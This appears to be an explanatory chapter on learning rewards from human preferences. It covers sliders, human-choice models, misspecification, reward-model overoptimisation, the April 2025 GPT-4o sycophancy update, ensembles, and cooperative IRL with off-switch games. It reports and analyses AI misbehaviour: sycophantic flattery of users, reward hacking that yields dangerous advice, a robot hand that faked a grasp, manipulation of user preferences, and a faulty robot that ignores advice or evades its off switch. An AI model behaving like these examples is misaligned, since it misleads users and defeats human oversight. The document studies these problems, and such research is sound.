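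A slider lets a person show how much better one option is without naming a number. In 2021, Nils Wilde, Erdem Bıyık, Dorsa Sadigh and Stephen Smith proposed using sliders to teach robots. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) explains what the answers reveal when the reward is a weighted sum of features and the person makes no mistakes. An ordinary comparison rules out all the weights on one side of a boundary. A slider position between the middle and the end gives an equation that the weights must satisfy, and a position at the end rules out more weights than an ordinary comparison.

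For example, suppose the walker compares the dry path of length 4 with the muddy path of length 2, and the end of the slider means a difference in reward of at least 2. An ordinary choice of the dry path shows only that M > 2L. If the walker moves the slider halfway towards the dry path, then M − 2L = 1. After the flood lengthens the dry path to 6, the walker leaves the slider in the middle, so M = 4L. These two answers give L = 0.5 and M = 2, whereas maximum-entropy IRL needed the frequencies of many trips to work out both penalties.

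Real answers are less exact, and the end of the slider may mean different things to different people. If the end meant a difference of 4 to the walker, both penalties would double, but their ratio would stay the same. The walker's own choices wouldn't change, but any average across several people would.

### Cost, comparability and precision

The table compares the methods when people answer without mistakes.

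| Method | Extra cost per comparison | Comparable across people? | What it adds to the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded labels | One more choice | Only if people use the grades in the same way | A range for the difference, once the thresholds are known |
| Asking which preference is stronger | A further question about two comparisons | No shared scale needed, but people may disagree | The order of two differences |
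| Response time | Almost none | Not without adjusting for each person's speed | A rough order of differences within a group |
| Agreement | Several labellers per pair | Gives each labeller equal weight | A rough order of differences |
| Willingness to pay | About 6–10% more time | Only after rescaling | The size of the difference in a common unit |
| Slider | Setting a position | Only if the ends mean the same to everyone | The size of the difference, or a minimum at the end |

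A developer with a single set of priorities doesn't need strengths that are comparable across people. Asking which of two improvements matters more, or how much each is worth, can show how to weigh an improvement on one prompt against an improvement on another. Grades such as "significantly better" may be enough if the labeller uses them for how important the difference is rather than how obvious it is, so the instructions should make this clear.

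Averaging over many people is harder. If a wealthy labeller offers $10 for an improvement and a poorer one offers $1, the poorer one may still need it more. Dividing each person's offers by their standard deviation removes differences in wealth, but it also removes real differences in how much people care. In the earlier example of Pell Grants, it could give less weight to the students who badly need the information. How to compare strength between people is partly a moral question, so it can't be resolved just by measuring each person's preferences more precisely.

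## What happens when people do not choose as the model assumes?

Every method so far assumes something about how people turn what they want into what they choose. The usual assumption is noisy-rational choice, under which mistakes are random and serious mistakes are rare. But people also make systematic mistakes. They put off tasks they mean to do, and in one experiment the last digits of participants' social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. An algorithm that models all mistakes as random will treat a systematic one as evidence of what the person wants.

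### Separating goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we can learn from behaviour if we assume nothing about how well people choose. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, the rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases. A pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

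Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove that any reward function is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner, meaning a model of how the person turns rewards into actions. The proof is short because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always outputs the observed policy. A walker who always takes the dry path may dislike mud and plan well, or may love mud and always pick the worse option. Observing the walker in more environments can reduce the ambiguity that remains under a correct human model, but it can't resolve this one, because the theorem holds even if we know what the person would do in every situation.

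Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a poker game. Alice has a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards would give Bob a better hand, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and expect to win because the odds favour her, overlooking Bob's confidence. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and expect to lose because he seems so sure of himself, overlooking the odds. Both explanations fit the call, even though the two goals give opposite rewards in this hand.

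When many explanations fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Three useless pairs turn out to be among the simplest:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Ignore the reward and do what the person does | 0 everywhere |
| Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
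| Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |

Each of these programs is little more than a description of the person's behaviour. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour must also contain that description, so no fitting pair can be much shorter. A preference for simplicity also can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. If a planner and a reward function fit, so do the reversed planner and the negated reward function, and reversing both adds almost nothing to the program's length.

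Part of this argument is Armstrong and Mindermann's unproven conjecture that a realistic account of a person is more complex than the useless pairs, though they give good reasons to expect this. For example, the account would have to specify why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people pay for chocolate more than what they pay for wine. The results also assume a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which the true pair has the shortest program.

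### Assuming or learning the mistakes

We can infer a reward from behaviour once we assume something about the planner, the process that turns a person's reward into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because observation alone can't establish them. Noisy-rational choice, for example, assumes that people are more likely to choose better options, which rules out a walker who loves mud but always avoids it.

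People make similar assumptions about one another all the time, and their judgements often agree. To find out what Alice wants, we could watch her play poker when she can see Bob's cards. If she then calls only with the better hand, most people would conclude that she wants money. That conclusion is reasonable, but it assumes that she isn't making some other mistake.

Another approach is to learn a person's mistakes from tasks where we know the goal. Suppose a driver is paid only for speed but takes a familiar road on half of all trips, even though it is five minutes slower. If the same driver also takes it on half of private trips, habit can explain the choice, and we needn't infer that the familiar road is more pleasant. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) explores ways to learn the planner, the process that turns a person's goals into actions, from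 data. This approach still assumes that people make the same mistakes whether or not we know their goal.

A systematic mistake can even help an algorithm learn what a person values, if the algorithm models the mistake correctly. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person stands near a hole with a reward on either side. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so the algorithm can't learn from this choice which reward they prefer. An over-optimistic person risks heading for the larger reward, so the algorithm can infer which one they value more.

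### Judging a clip by its reward or by its regret

Comparisons also need a model of how people answer. The 2017 experiment assumed that people compare the sums of the rewards within two clips. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this the partial-return model. They propose that people instead judge a clip by its regret, or how far it falls short of the best available course. If V(s) is the best return achievable from state s and outcomes are certain, then

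regret = V(start of clip) − [reward in clip + V(end of clip)].

The probability of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is σ(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1).

For example, suppose a vacuum robot loses 1 point for each step, gains 10 for reaching its dock, and starts five steps away. The best return from the start is 10 − 5 = 5. In the first clip, the robot takes two steps away from the dock and gains 1 for cleaning a speck of dust. In the second, it takes two steps towards the dock.

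| | Reward in clip | Best return from the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the dock | −2 + 1 = −1 | 10 − 7 = 3 | 5 − (−1 + 3) = 3 |
| Towards the dock | −2 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 5 − (−2 + 7) = 0 |

The partial-return model predicts that people prefer the clip with the dust 73% of the time. The regret model predicts that they prefer the other clip 95% of the time, because that clip ends with the robot closer to its dock.

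When outcomes are uncertain, the regret model compares each action's expected return with the best expected return available, so a lucky outcome doesn't improve an action's score. The partial-return model gives buying a winning lottery ticket a high score, even though buying it may have been a bad decision.

#### What each model can identify

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons under the regret model, with or without noise, determine a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. The partial-return model has no such guarantee if the comparisons are noiseless, if tasks can vary in length, or if clips last one step and the discount factor is unknown.

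In one example, a safe action gives 0, while a risky one gives either a prize or a loss of 10 with equal probability. The risky action is better only if the prize is worth more than 10. Under the partial-return model, a person who makes no random errors ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, whether the prize is worth 9 or 11. Under the regret model, the same person ranks both risky outcomes above safety if the prize is worth 11 and below it if the prize is worth 9, so these rankings show which action is better, much as a choice between lotteries would.

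The regret model achieves this by relying on the person to work out which action is best, which is much of the problem the agent was supposed to solve. The guarantee also holds only in the original environment. In the example, prizes of 6 and 9 produce the same noiseless answers. But if the chance of winning rises to 60%, the risky action is worthwhile only for prizes above about 6.7, so the agent should take it for a prize of 9 but not for one of 6.

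#### Human comparisons

Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. Participants learned the rules of a game in which a van earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, with a deduction for each move. They then compared short clips of the van.

The regret model had an average prediction loss of 0.57, which means it typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the answer a person gave. The partial-return model had a loss of 0.62, or about 54%, and random guessing would have a loss of 0.69, or about 50%. The regret model was clearly better, but neither model explained most of the variation.

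The regret model also led to near-optimal policies more often with roughly 18 to 90 training comparisons. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal policies, although the regret model's usually scored slightly higher. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons to help the partial-return model, which did worse than acting at random without them.

The distinction currently matters less for language models, because most RLHF treats a whole response as one step, which makes the two models largely the same. They could differ again if people compare parts of long conversations or tasks.

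### Influencing how people answer

Researchers can try to get people to answer as the model assumes, instead of changing the model to fit people. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of doing this with the same kind of delivery game. They showed people each clip's partial return or regret, trained them to calculate one of these numbers, or changed the standard question, "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage answers based on partial return, they asked which path had better immediate outcomes. To encourage answers based on regret, they asked which path reflected better decision-making.

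| Intervention | Target model | Did answers move closer to it? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Displaying the number | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training in the same game | Partial return | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Training in the same game | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
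| Training, then a different game | Regret | No | Yes |
| Changing the question | Partial return | Slightly | Yes |
| Changing the question | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |

Displaying the number is only a proof of concept, since it requires the true reward. Training and rewording could work in practice, but the experiments used groups of only nine or ten people, and the researchers judged whether the learned reward had improved by inspecting performance curves. They suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game tired people out. In a version of the game with random outcomes, neither reworded question moved answers significantly towards the model it was meant to encourage, and one moved them towards a different model.

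Getting people to choose more as the model assumes does not always improve the learned reward. People trained to use partial return followed that model more closely, but the reward learned from their choices got worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of identifying the reward with the partial-return model.

They also say that the interventions change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. This is plausible in a game where the researchers set the rewards, but it would be harder to check with opinions about chatbot responses, where training labellers could also change what they value.

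### How small modelling errors become large reward errors

No model of how people choose will be exactly right, so it matters how sensitive the learned reward is to errors in the model. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) derives exact conditions under which behaviour can depart from the assumed model without the reward error exceeding a chosen threshold. Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild departures can cause very large errors in the reward.

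Rare mistakes can cause large errors in the inferred reward. Suppose the reward for steering into a wall is 100 lower than the reward for staying on the road. A noisy-rational driver with β = 1 would practically never steer into the wall. If a real driver does so by accident once in 10,000 trips, fitting the noisy-rational model gives a gap of only ln 9,999 ≈ 9.2. The crash rate differs from the prediction by only 0.01 percentage points, but the inferred gap is too small by more than 90. An agent with the inferred reward would accept a crash risk of nearly 10% for a manoeuvre that gains 1 if it succeeds, instead of about 1% with the true reward.

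A wrong discount factor can have a similar effect. Suppose a person is indifferent between a reward of 10 now and a larger one in 100 steps. With γ = 0.99, the later reward must be worth 10 / 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 27. With γ = 0.95, it must be worth about 1,690.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports more optimistic results. In its simulations of various human biases, small errors in the human model did not lead to large errors in the learned reward when certain conditions on that model were likely to hold. Under the paper's assumptions, improving the human model also steadily improves the learned reward. These results are compatible with the less optimistic ones, because some small departures from the model can ruin the learned reward even though many common ones do not. But a researcher who doesn't know which kind of departure a labeller makes can't rely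 on the optimistic results.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists two ways to reduce modelling errors: adding more detail by hand or learning the behavioural model from data. Adding a small chance of a slip to the driver's model would prevent the false estimate of 9.2. The data would then show only that the gap is large, so the researcher would need other evidence, such as comparisons between risks, to measure it.

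### People who are still learning

People often make choices before they know what they like. Someone new to films may try several genres before settling on thrillers, and a recommendation system that treats the early choices as settled preferences will misjudge that person's taste. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies how much an observer can infer about preferences in such cases.

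One analysis first assumes only that the person's average shortfall from the best course of action shrinks towards zero. When the person faces the same choice repeatedly, the observer can predict that their latest action is best. The observer's total shortfall is then at most 1 more than the person's own. But no method can guarantee accurate estimates of the whole reward function. If a viewer ends up watching only thrillers, for example, the observer cannot tell whether comedies are almost as good or much worse.

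The observer can infer the rewards from the overall frequency of each choice if the person is noisy-rational, their estimates of the rewards approach the true ones quickly enough, and β and the sum of the rewards are known. Suppose a viewer with β = 1 picks thrillers half the time for the first 100 films and 80% of the time afterwards. The true gap in value is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The observer would estimate 0.62 after 200 films, 1.21 after 1,000 and 1.37 after 10,000. The early choices gradually stop mattering, but a real recommendation system may not have 10,000 choices to learn from.

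### Systems that change what people want

The reward a person acts on can change, even though the learner estimates it as fixed. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that preferences vary with age, hunger and how a question is phrased. For instance, people favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. Making a choice can also change what people value afterwards, especially if their initial preference was weak.

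AI systems can influence the preferences they are supposed to learn. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* that RLHF implicitly assumes fixed preferences, though a language model's earlier answers may affect how people judge later ones. They cite a 2024 proposal by Carroll and colleagues to model alignment as a decision process in which interacting with AI can change people's preferences. The designer then has to decide whether the system should serve the preferences people had before it influenced them, the ones they have afterwards, or some combination.

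Armstrong and Mindermann show why this choice matters. Suppose a recommendation system can either serve a user's present interests, for a return of 10, or give the user a new interest that is easy to satisfy, for a return of 100 by the new standard and 5 by the old one. If the system assigns a 10% probability to the new standard being right, changing the user's interests has an expected return of 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5, which is more than 10. The system would therefore change them even though it assigns a 90% probability to the old standard being right.

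A rule against all influence would be too strict, since teaching also changes what people want. Kanwal and Tran suggest judging influence by criteria such as whether people endorse the change on reflection and whether the system has manipulated them. These criteria are sensible, but applying them requires human judgement, which the same system may have influenced.

### Agreed axioms instead of observed choices

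Rodemann and colleagues argue that people are better at stating principles of rational choice than at following them. Many people accept transitivity, for example, but still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when there are many options. An AI that copies these choices would repeat their inconsistencies instead of helping people get what they want. Rodemann and colleagues would therefore start from explicit axioms that people agree on, and check and adjust the system after training. They also warn that unrepresentative samples and people's tendency to pick the first or last option cause biases that don't shrink as datasets grow.

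After each answer, one recommended method adds every preference that transitivity implies. If somebody prefers A to B and B to C, the method records that they prefer A to C without asking them. This saves questions and prevents cycles, but it can also spread mistakes. Suppose the person really ranks C above A and A above B. They correctly say that they prefer A to B, then mistakenly say that they prefer B to C. The method wrongly records that they prefer A to C, so the person is never asked to compare A with C, which would have exposed the mistake.

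Reward learning already imposes transitivity, because numerical rewards can't represent a cycle in which someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Axioms such as transitivity restrict only the form of a person's preferences. They don't determine whether a patient cares more about living longer or avoiding pain, so researchers still need evidence from people.

Other axioms, such as independence, are less widely accepted. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study of the Allais paradox by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, in which people disagreed about which answer was rational and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Someone would have to decide whether to impose independence on people who reject it.

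Rodemann and colleagues support their case with an experiment on two ways of choosing words from a language model's predictions. One method scored higher for similarity to human writing (87% to 83%), while the other scored higher on explicit criteria of coherence and variety (90% to 82%). Human judges also preferred the second method, 66% of the time for coherence and 59% for fluency. This is good evidence against using similarity to human writing as a measure of quality. But the experiment relies on human comparisons to decide which score is right, so it also supports learning from such comparisons.

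Rodemann and colleagues acknowledge that learning from people can make small models perform well on clearly defined tasks, and that rejecting human data altogether could produce systems that don't meet people's needs. They are therefore closer to calling for explicit assumptions than to rejecting reward learning.

### Doubts about preferences as the target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the more basic objection that preferences don't capture the full content of human values, and that a single utility function can misrepresent values that people can't compare. They would instead align an AI system with standards that suit its role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on.

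A patient with a viral infection may prefer a doctor who prescribes antibiotics, but a good doctor will refuse because antibiotics won't help. Training on the patient's ratings would reward the doctor who prescribes them. Kanwal and Tran distinguish between immediate wants, practical goals, personal commitments and values. This raises a similar problem, because a single comparison doesn't show which of these the person used to answer it.

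Defenders of reward learning can reply that choices and comparisons are evidence of what people want, not the definition of it. On this view, the patient's request is evidence of a desire to get well and a false belief about antibiotics. The algorithm needs a better model of the patient, and the label should perhaps come from a doctor or from a patient who knows the facts. This reply is strongest when the person has a clear goal and makes an identifiable mistake. It is weaker when the person has no settled preference, or when their answer depends on how the question is asked.

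Reward learning is still useful when people have agreed on a standard for an assistant's behaviour. For example, a standard that requires an assistant to be honest and kind doesn't specify how bluntly the assistant should describe a serious diagnosis. Developers could ask people which of two responses better meets the standard, and train a reward model on the answers. The labellers would judge by a shared standard instead of their personal tastes, but the developers would still need to model how people apply the standard and what mistakes they make.

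## Does optimising a learned reward avoid the failures of a hand-written one?

A learned reward is still open to reward hacking, as a hand-written one is, because it only approximates what people want. A policy trained hard against a reward model tends to find responses that the model scores too highly. At first, training improves both the scores and the true quality of the responses, but past some point the scores can keep rising while quality falls. Researchers call this form of reward hacking overoptimisation.

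### How a rare error can ruin a policy

Suppose a language model is equally likely to give any of 1,000 responses to a prompt. For 999 of them, the true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores these correctly. The last response is dangerous advice with a true reward of −10, but the reward model gives it 5. The average error is 15 / 1,000 = 0.015. The reward model also ranks 99.8% of random pairs correctly, because only two pairs in 1,000 include the dangerous response.

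The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and the system returns the one with the highest score.

| n | Chance of returning the dangerous response | Average score from the reward model | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.4 | −0.06 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 3.5 | −6.0 |

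A policy trained without a limit would learn to give only the dangerous response. Its regret, the gap between the best achievable true reward and its own, would be about 11. A low average error doesn't guarantee low regret, because the average covers the responses the policy gave before training, and training changes which responses it gives. For the same reason, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) concludes that a reward model's accuracy alone does not always show how badly a policy trained on it will overoptimise.

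Which responses a reward model misjudges matters more than how many. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) calculates that if a reward model reverses the order of the best responses, the policy's win rate looks acceptable while the policy stays near its starting point, then collapses as it moves away. But if the reward model ranks only the top 10% of responses correctly and misjudges the rest, moderate training still brings the win rate close to the best possible. Some errors do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every true reward, which leaves the ranking unchanged however many responses the system samples.

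### Measuring overoptimisation

Researchers had often seen overoptimisation but had not measured it carefully, because tracking true quality throughout training takes a great many human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. They then optimised language models against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

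The gold score first rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d).

Here α measures how quickly optimisation raises the score at first, and β measures how quickly that benefit shrinks. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n score is 0.8 at a divergence of 1, peaks at 1.25 at a divergence of 6.25, and falls back to 0.8 at 16. The divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so this peak would come at about n = 1,400.

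Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at about the same divergence.

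Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the errors and the true reward are independent and normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for errors that inflate the score, but the true reward still rises. When the two vary equally, it rises by an average of half a point for each point gained on the proxy.

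The gold model makes the experiment affordable, but it is also a reward model and may make some of the same errors as the proxies. The experiment also leaves out any difference between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. A gold model trained on such feedback would count that as a success.

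### Measurements on newer models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each could reach on 128 new prompts. This peak grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

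That growth is very slow. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) from 2.5 to 3.6, and another rise of the same size would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. With the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted about as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed language model and used no human labels.

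Reinforcement learning still produces the same rise and fall in independent test scores. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained language models on medical prompts, using scores from lists of explicit criteria, and tested them on a different set of medical questions. The test score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the score used in training rose to 72%. On science questions, the test score fell 22 percentage points from its peak within 600 steps. Because the criteria were explicit, the problem isn't limited to neural networks trained on comparisons.

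Leaving out the reward model, as DPO does, doesn't prevent overoptimisation either. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that DPO and related methods deteriorate in a similar way when the policy moves far from its starting point. It also reports that reward models that reason in writing before scoring beat simpler ones on validation data, but that this advantage shrinks and often reverses when a policy is trained against them.

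### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the best-documented case in a widely used product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

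OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, which cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

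Before release, OpenAI's standard tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results, a decision it later called wrong. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

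The user trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward signal, so it probably shared that signal's bias. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. But OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment that removes one change at a time, so we don't know how much the ratings contributed.

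The case also differs from the experiments with gold models, where the reward stays fixed and the policy moves too far. Here OpenAI changed the reward by adding a signal and shifting the balance between signals. People supplied the ratings, but developers still had to decide how much weight to give them relative to the other signals. Designers face the same problem when they write a driving reward by hand and have to decide how much each term counts.

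### Staying close to the starting policy

In the example with 1,000 responses, the best policy under RLHF's KL penalty gives the dangerous response 0.9% of the time when the penalty strength is 2, 8% when it is 1, and 87% when it is 0.5. A strong penalty limits the damage, but it also limits how much the policy can improve its choice among the other 999 responses.

Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping training early. At any given divergence, policies trained with and without it had about the same gold score, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. The penalty therefore helps only if somebody knows how far the policy can safely diverge. Developers can't find that limit from the proxy's score, because it keeps rising past that point, so they need fresh human judgements or another independent test.

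The theory that Aouad and colleagues propose gives a rough guide. In their model, the achievable gain is at most proportional to

√(min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the permitted divergence and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further can't raise the limit, so the permitted divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The model treats the true rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution, which ignores the similarities that real reward models learn from.

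### Ensembles and pessimism

Another remedy is to train several reward models and distrust responses on which they disagree. Sun and van der Schaar describe such ensembles as a practical way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty. Suppose four reward models score the dangerous response 5, 4, 2 and −6, and all give the best safe response 1. The dangerous response averages 1.25, so a policy trained on the average score would still choose it. A pessimistic policy that uses the lowest score would reject it.

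Aouad and colleagues review several studies in which ensembles or pessimistic scores reduced overoptimisation. They also cite a 2023 proof by Zhu and colleagues that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail where a pessimistic one succeeds, provided the comparisons cover the right responses. But Eisenstein and colleagues wrote in 2023 that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Reward models trained on the same data can make the same mistake. If labellers consistently prefer flattery, every member of the ensemble will learn to reward it, so disagreement among them will not reveal the error.

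### Fresh comparisons during training

Having labellers compare the policy's latest responses provides data on the kinds of responses it is starting to produce. Once the dangerous response becomes common, labellers will see it, and the next reward model can learn to penalise it. The Pong agent in the 2017 experiment needed this kind of correction.

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to estimate the benefit. If developers divide the total distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by β × d × log k. With invented values of α = 1, β = 0.3 and d = 10, one round gives a score of 3.1, two give 5.2 and four give 7.3. Doubling the number of rounds always adds the same amount, so each extra round adds less than the last. The estimate assumes α and β stay the same in every round, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail beyond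 some number of rounds. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also reports diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

New comparisons correct errors in the learned reward that labellers can see, but they don't help when a response misleads the labellers, and may even reinforce the error.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

The remedies so far try to make a single estimate of the reward safer to maximise. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead have the machine remain uncertain about the reward and keep learning it from the person. They describe a game between a person and a robot. At each step both see the state and choose an action, and both receive the same reward,

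R(s, person's action, robot's action; θ),

where θ describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value and updates these as it observes the person.

Ordinary IRL assumes that the person performs the task as well as possible, without considering what the robot will learn from watching. In the game, the person may do better by teaching. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Two staples are worth 1.02, slightly more than the 1.00 from one of each. But if the person makes two staples, a robot that expects ordinary expert behaviour would infer a clear preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person therefore loses 0.02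 on the first two items by making one of each, but gains 4.1 on the items the robot makes.

#### Acting or asking

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same idea to a robot that a person can switch off. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide. Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to throw away a pile of papers. Throwing them away is worth 10 if they are rubbish, which the robot believes is 80% likely, and −20 if the person needs them, which it believes is 20% likely.

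| Robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Throw the papers away | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Ask first | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 |

Asking is better by 4 because the person stops the robot exactly when the plan is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

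The advantage of asking shrinks if the person makes mistakes. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 8 − 12e, so the robot should act without asking once e exceeds one third. This can be reasonable. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

The advantage also disappears as the robot becomes certain. If it puts the chance of rubbish at 99.9%, asking a perfectly rational person gains only 0.02, and asking someone who errs 10% of the time is worse than acting without asking. Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve this, because it then can't identify plans worth proposing. In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had.

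#### When the prior is wrong

These results assume that the robot starts with the right set of possibilities for what the person wants, and the right probability for each. If the designer left out the possibility that the person needs the papers, the robot will calculate no benefit from asking. If the person then tries to stop it, the robot will treat the attempt as the person's mistake.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) describes a case with a programming error. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. The person knows which value is correct. There is a 10% chance that a sign error makes the robot read −50 as 54. A robot with this error takes the risky action whatever the person advises, because both 2 and 54 are more than 1. The error and the −50 value occur together in 5% of cases, and the loss of 50 in those cases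 lowers the average by 2.5. Since no case can earn more than 2, the average is negative whatever the person does.

An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot expects to gain by continuing. If the designer programs the robot always to obey, the person can recommend the safe action and switch off any robot that ignores the advice, which gives an average of 0.9. But the faulty robot may then find a way to avoid the switch. If the designer instead rewards the robot for being off, a working robot would also switch itself off.

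Carey argues that an off switch is for cases where everything else has failed, so it shouldn't depend on a correct prior. This is a strong objection to relying on the robot's uncertainty about the reward alone. That uncertainty still helps when the robot considers the true reward possible, and a designer can combine it with a separate, simpler mechanism for stopping the robot.

### Failures removed, reduced and moved

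Learning a reward changes each of the main failures of hand-written rewards differently.

| Failure of a hand-written reward | Effect of learning the reward |
|---|---|
| Nobody can put the goal into a formula | Removed where people can recognise a good result, as with the backflip |
| The designer forgets something important | Reduced, because labellers can react to it if it differs between the options they see |
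| The exchange rates are wrong | Reduced if the data reveal strength of preference; otherwise moved to the labels and to the weights that developers give to different signals |
| The agent meets a situation nobody foresaw | Reduced if people keep comparing new behaviour; otherwise moved to the reward model's guesses about unfamiliar cases |
| The agent exploits the gap between the reward and the goal | Moved from loopholes in a formula to errors in the reward model and in people's judgement |

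Learned rewards are also harder to check than written ones. Knox and colleagues did a short calculation with the published weights of a hand-written reward for driving through a junction, and found that it allowed far too many crashes. A neural reward model has no such short list of weights, so developers may discover a similar fault only after a policy has exploited it.
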